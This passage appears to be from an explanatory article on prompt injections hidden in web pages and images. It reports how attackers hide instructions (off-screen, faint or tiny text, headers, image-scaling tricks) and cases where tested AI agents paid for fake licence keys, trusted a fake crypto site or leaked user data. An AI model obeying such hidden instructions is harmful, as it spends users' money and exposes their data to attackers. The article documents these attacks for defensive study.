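About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of a page that browsers don't show. More than half of all injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends before the page itself. Others were in comments in the page's code or in metadata, such as the structured descriptions sites provide for search engines.

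Attackers who put instructions in ordinary page text mostly used the page's styling to hide them. The table lists the main methods. Many attackers combined several, so the counts overlap. The last column is inferred from how browsers draw pages.

| Method | Injections | Would it appear in a screenshot? |
|---|---|---|
| Colour close to the background | 2,397 | Yes, faintly, if nothing else hides it |
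| Another element on top | 1,860 | No |
| Position outside the visible area | 1,802 | Only if scrolling can reach it |
| Letters at most 1 pixel high | 1,358 | As specks at most |
| Container at most 1 pixel wide or high | 851 | Hardly |
| Setting that switches the text off | 281 | No |

An agent that works only from screenshots would be able to read very few of these instructions. Attackers usually target systems that read a page's code or extracted text, which can contain instructions that people can't read on the displayed page. A pixel perturbation has to be in the displayed page, where the user may see it too.

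One of Sewani's examples used letters 1 pixel high in an almost transparent white. At 1% opacity, text of any colour changes its background by at most 3 steps out of 255, which is within even a 4/255 limit. A model could hardly read such a line from a screenshot, so the attack depends on the agent reading the page's code.

The count of texts coloured close to their background probably includes some that people could read. Khodayari and colleagues classified text as hidden if its contrast ratio was below 4.5 to 1, W3C's minimum for ordinary text. Grey letters with a pixel value of 119 on white fall just below that ratio, but they differ from the background by 136 steps and are easy to see. The most common combination of hiding techniques also used tiny letters and covered the text with another element, so many of the texts would be hidden even without the faint colour.

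### Two campaigns and a scam advertisement

The first campaign Zscaler described used fake documentation for a Python library. The attacker told agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, placing these instructions far to the left of the visible page and repeating them in the metadata. The page also openly offered people the same purchase, so the attacker hid only the instructions to agents.

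Zscaler built a test agent that could browse and make payments, and ran it with 26 models, four of which paid. The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to present the fake site as the official one. Two of the 26 models accepted the fake site, each under different conditions, but none did when they also had the real site for comparison.

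Unit 42 describes a page selling military glasses at a fake discount that contained 24 hidden injections, some of which told an AI system to approve the advertisement. The attacker used zero-sized letters, white text on white and off-screen text, among other methods, and labelled several of them in the code. The attacker evidently expected a machine to review the page, but the visible page, with its invented comments, still had to convince human buyers. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such a page fooling an advertisement checker in actual use.

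Hiding text from people can make it easier for software to detect. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise 100 pages with injections, each in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of trials with plain text, 1.1% with HTML code and 0.2% with the full server response. The researchers suggest that the code reveals that the text is hidden, whereas plain text lacks that clue. The rates with code were also lower because many models failed on the longer inputs before producing a usable answer.

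### Why site owners hide these instructions

People may hide text for reasons other than avoiding detection. Khodayari and colleagues found that the site's own operator had written 78% of the injections in their data. There were 4,093 instructions to AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 injections were meant to make bots reveal themselves. Only 1,521 were meant to promote a product, source or person, and 13 were meant to extract secrets. A blogger may hide a line addressed to bots just to spare readers the clutter.

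The smaller group of scammers hides instructions for reasons closer to those in the attack papers. The fake DeBank site had to look genuine, and a visible paragraph ordering AI systems to rank it first would have made visitors suspicious. Its attacker only had to keep such text out of sight; the page didn't have to match an earlier version.

Some injections stay online for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues checked older copies of the affected Common Crawl pages. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection. The sample includes only pages that still had one in October 2025, so this doesn't show that hidden injections usually last a year. By January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary page text had disappeared, for example because a job listing had closed. Neither figure shows whether visitors noticed or reported the injections.

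### Faint words inside a picture

Instructions can also reach an agent through the image itself. Chaikin and Sahib, who work for the rival browser maker Brave, demonstrated this in October 2025 in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. They tested Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, which let users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. They put instructions in an image in faint light blue letters on a yellow background, and when a user took a screenshot, Comet treated the words as commands. They suspect that Comet used text-recognition software but could not confirm it because the browser's code is not public.

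They report that people can hardly see the text, but they describe no viewing test and give no colour values. Their choice of colours makes sense because blue contributes little to luminance. White letters on a pale yellow background with the values 255, 255 and 223 would differ from it by 32 steps in blue, twice the customary epsilon of 16/255, but the luminance contrast would be below 1%. Grey letters 16 steps darker than a white page would be within the epsilon limit but have a contrast of 7.3%.

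Large letters would still stand out by their tint. In small letters, people see yellow-blue differences less sharply than brightness differences, while software can compare the stored values directly. So whether a viewer notices such text depends on its colour, size and contrast, all of which epsilon measures poorly.

### Words that appear when the picture shrinks

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes images whose hidden text becomes readable only after an AI system shrinks them. The security firm used these images to extract user data through Google's Gemini command-line tool. It also lists Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant and the Genspark agent among the affected systems.

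The attack works because some resizing methods give certain pixels much more weight than their neighbours. In an extreme case, the software keeps only one pixel from each block of nine. An attacker could darken only the kept pixels, which would form solid letters in the small version but scattered dots in the original. If the software averaged all nine equally, the attack would fail because the text would be about as dark in the original as in the small version.

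On a white background, darkening one pixel in nine by 100 steps removes about 7.5% of the light. People might miss the separate dots on a high-density screen, but the letters would probably appear as pale grey shapes. Other backgrounds may hide the letters better. TechRadar's *AI chatbot users beware* describes a Trail of Bits demonstration in which black text emerged from dark areas of a picture. A change of 100 steps is more than six times the usual epsilon limit, so a filter based on that limit would reject the picture even if viewers noticed nothing.

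An abstract for the firm's talk at the Black Hat security conference, reproduced in Thinkst's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), calls the changes "invisible pixel perturbations". The attacker uses optimisation to find these small-scale pixel changes. According to a talk description published by AI Tinkerers, which hosts events for AI developers, the optimisation targets a particular resizing method. It doesn't need the model's gradients, because the result is ordinary text that the model can read.

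| Method | What the attacker needs to know | What affects whether people see it |
|---|---|---|
| Text kept off the screen | That the agent reads the page's code | People see it only if they open the code |
| Faint text in a picture | That the agent reads text in images | Contrast, colour and letter size |
| Text that appears after shrinking | How the system resizes images | Spacing of the dots, background and zoom |
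| Optimised perturbation | The target model's parameters, or those of a similar model | Epsilon, coarseness and background |

This gives written instructions an advantage against commercial agents. The parameters of these agents are usually secret, and perturbations seldom transfer well between unrelated models. But anyone who sees the model's version of the picture can read the attack, although SecurityWeek notes that users of a command-line tool may never see that version.

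### Why the surveys would probably miss a perturbation

None of these surveys reports an optimised pixel perturbation on a real website. The demonstrations by Brave and Trail of Bits affected commercial products, but researchers made the images. The closest case in the surveys is Unit 42's scam advertisement, which also drew text on a canvas, a page element that stores text as pixels. Those pixels still formed words, though software would need text recognition to read them.

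The surveys found no perturbations, but that is weak evidence that nobody uses them. Google, Khodayari and colleagues, and Sewani all started with written phrases. A perturbed product photograph contains no such phrase, and the page's code looks the same. An attack on a whole page, such as WebInject, would need a script to alter the pixels, but that script need not contain those phrases either. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect attacks through images. They also note that a site can show an altered page only to AI agents, in which case an archive would store the clean version.

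Suppose someone puts the chance that perturbation attacks are in use on real sites at 20%. If a survey would detect them 90% of the time, finding none should lower that estimate to about 2%. If it would detect them only 1% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 19.8%. The phrase searches are much closer to the second case.

There are better reasons to think such attacks are rare. Google describes most of the injections it found as simple, and saw little use of the advanced methods that researchers published in 2025. Hiding a sentence takes one line of styling, far less work than computing a perturbation. As long as many AI systems read page text, attackers have little reason to choose the harder method. That could change if more agents worked only from screenshots, because most of the hidden text in these surveys would not reach them.

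To look for perturbations directly, researchers would have to collect the pictures and run models on them. They could compare a model's response to each picture with its response to a slightly blurred or noisy copy, since blur and noise stop some perturbations from working. A changed response would only justify a closer look, because noise also led agents to make mistakes on clean pages in Han and colleagues' tests.
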